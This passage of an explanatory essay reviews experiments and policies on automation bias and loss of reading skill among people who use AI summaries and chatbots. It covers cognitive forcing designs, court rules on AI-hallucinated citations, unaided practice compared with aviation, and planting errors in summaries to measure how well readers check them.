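Feedback reduced requests for full answers and appears to have raised test scores, although the gain was small enough that chance could plausibly explain it. Feedback seems to have worked by interrupting a habit. After getting one full answer, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. Points made people use the AI less in general but did not improve their scores.

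Having to ask for the answer may also have helped. Fewer than 40% of the people in Maier and colleagues' experiment who had AI without feedback or points ever requested a full answer, whereas 61% of the AI users in Grace Liu's second fraction experiment said they had used it mainly to get answers. This difference could explain why Maier and colleagues found no clear harm from AI access, though the experiments differed in other ways.

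A reading tool could give similar feedback, such as showing a trainee that she has asked for the meaning of six of the last eight clauses. No experiment has tried this with close reading. The fraction test also came straight after practice, so it measured unaided performance but not lasting skill.

### Committing to a reading first

Software can withhold the AI's answer until the user has recorded her own. Before seeing a summary of the storage contract, a lawyer would have to write down who pays for a loss, under what condition, and the words that support her answer. If she writes "only if the warehouse's negligence was the sole cause" and the summary doesn't include that condition, she will see the conflict at once.

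Such designs, called cognitive forcing, reduce automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). Across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

Cognitive forcing does not always work, however. Three versions of it failed to reduce bias in an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. They helped least with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the most likely to accept an AI summary without question. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the most effective designs also tend to frustrate users the most, so a law firm that introduced one would probably have to make it compulsory.

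All this evidence concerns accuracy while the AI is available. Writing down a reading first should also give people practice in close reading, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Reading before asking

Reading the source before opening the chatbot follows the same principle without special software. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested this with 393 Americans who played city council members. A company had contaminated the local water and offered to deal with the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay on whether to accept the offer.

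The researchers gave participants either 10 or 30 minutes and varied when participants could use a chatbot that had all the documents. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on the documents' trustworthiness, and lost points for errors. Afterwards, participants summarised the documents they could remember.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled out of 7, 30 minutes |
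|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People who had 30 minutes and started without the chatbot tended to write better essays, but the differences between individual groups could be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that people who had the chatbot throughout remembered less than people who never had it. They were also worse at judging which documents to trust.

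Using the chatbot at the end had one advantage over not using it at all, in that it made essays less one-sided without reducing the number of arguments. Eight people who had argued only against the company's offer added arguments in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's answers.

When people had 10 minutes, the pattern reversed, and those who had to wait for the chatbot wrote the worst essays. Many said they couldn't make good use of it in the time left. Reading first is therefore poor advice for someone with no time to read, and lack of time is often why people turn to AI.

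In *AI-Generated Reading Summaries Are Enough*, Eaton (2026), who teaches writing at the University of Toronto Mississauga, tells students to read a text before they summarise it with AI. They can then generate a summary of each section, combine the summaries and look for what is missing. He says this should make reading take longer. His advice comes from teaching and interviews rather than a trial, but the exercise makes students practise finding what a summary leaves out.

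Readers can also limit AI to small steps that they can check, such as finding every clause that mentions negligence. The course for Pakistani judges encouraged something similar, but nobody tested whether it made them better readers. The Minnesota law students also used AI in fixed steps and did well, but no comparison group used AI without those steps.

### What courts make lawyers certify

Court rules give lawyers a stronger reason to check without restricting the tools they use. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) requires everyone who signs a court filing to vouch that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June 2026 and also applies to people without a lawyer. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

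The rule replaced local orders that had made people disclose their use of AI, and Florida's courts may no longer require it. This makes sense, because an invented case does the same damage whether it came from a chatbot or a careless human assistant.

The rule does not define "accurately cited", so it is unclear how much reading it requires. A lawyer can comply by looking the case up in a database if the phrase covers only names, dates and page numbers, but she has to read the judgment if it also means that the case supports her argument. Signers must confirm that they have read their own filing, but not that they have read the authorities it cites. California's proposed rule is clearer on this point because it also covers misstated authorities.

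Nobody has yet measured whether Florida's rule reduces errors, and experience elsewhere gives little reason to expect that it will. Lawyers already had a duty to check, and courts had imposed fines of up to nearly $60,000. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that inconsistent orders and penalties have done little to stop fake citations. By the start of June 2026, Charlotin's database contained 1,058 American cases of improper AI use in filings, about 40% of them involving lawyers, according to UNC Law Library. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson find in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that the number of cases is still rising among both lawyers and people who represent themselves.

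These counts cannot show that penalties failed, because the counts might have been even higher without penalties. Software that looks up every citation could catch most invented cases before filing, but not real cases that were misread.

In November 2026, the federal appeals court for the 10th Circuit went further and required human review of every filing prepared with AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). But a judge who receives a filing usually can't tell whether the reviewer read it carefully or skimmed it in two minutes.

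### Unaided practice and the example of aviation

Aviation regulators have faced a similar problem. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), concerned about a rise in manual handling errors, urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed, both on ordinary flights and in training. Airlines could decide how far to follow this advice.

Nobody can say whether it worked. In 2016 the US transportation department's inspector general reported that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand and had no adequate process for assessing their manual skills. Airlines have since had to train pilots in certain manual manoeuvres in a simulator, so pilots at least get that practice.

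The advice may also have focused on the wrong skill. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble with navigation and failed instruments than with steering, and flying by hand in good weather gives little practice with those problems.

Once a month, a law firm could give each lawyer an unfamiliar contract and an hour to read it without AI, then have a colleague challenge the lawyer's reading of a disputed clause. This would be better practice than telling lawyers to open more contracts. At $300 an hour, it would cost $3,600 a year per lawyer, plus the colleague's time.

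The evidence that such practice preserves skill is indirect. The Japanese doctors who regularly did colonoscopies without AI showed no decline over three years, but the study had no comparison group that always used AI. Regular tests without AI would show whether people are losing skill, and might give them a reason to practise. But tests alone are not enough, since many of the Turkish pupils let the ordinary chatbot do their practice even though they faced a graded exam.

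### Planted errors

An employer can find out how well people check by putting errors into some AI summaries and counting how many they catch. Airport security does something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons.

Planted errors may also keep readers alert. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If reading works the same way, real errors in AI summaries will become easier to miss as the summaries improve and errors become rarer.

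The method also allows an employer to estimate how many real errors remain:

total real errors ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

Suppose a firm plants 20 errors in a batch of contract summaries, and its lawyers find 16 of them (80%) along with 12 real errors. The batch probably contained about 15 real errors, so about three remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the lawyers' true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, so between one and nine real errors could remain.

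The calculation also works only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the firm plants wrong dates while the AI omits words like "solely", the firm will overestimate how many of the AI's errors its lawyers catch. The firm must also remove every planted error before a client relies on the summary.

No known study has tested regularly planting errors in AI summaries as a safeguard for people who read with AI. Such tests would measure how well people check when they have a summary, so a firm would still need to test separately whether its lawyers can read a contract without AI.

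### Evasion and readers who need help

People can evade almost any of these practices. A student whose tutor gives only hints can open another chatbot on her phone, and a lawyer who has to write down her own interpretation first can paste in one from an AI. The English pupils who took notes alongside a chatbot gained little, probably because many copied its answers. Supervision prevents most of this, but a firm or university can supervise only a small part of anyone's reading.

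Strict rules would also exclude some people from texts they can now use. A blind student may need software to read a judgment aloud. A patient with no medical training may not be able to follow a research paper, so telling them to read it first would be pointless. Even the grey text in the experiment by Gu and colleagues was too faint for one participant to read comfortably.

Defining "unaided" as without an AI interpretation, rather than without any technology, resolves much of the conflict. Software that reads the storage contract aloud keeps the word "solely", so a blind student can use it in a close-reading exam. A simplified or translated version may lose the word. Readers who need such a version should have the original beside it, with each passage linked to the matching words, so that they can at least ask someone else to check a sentence that matters to them.
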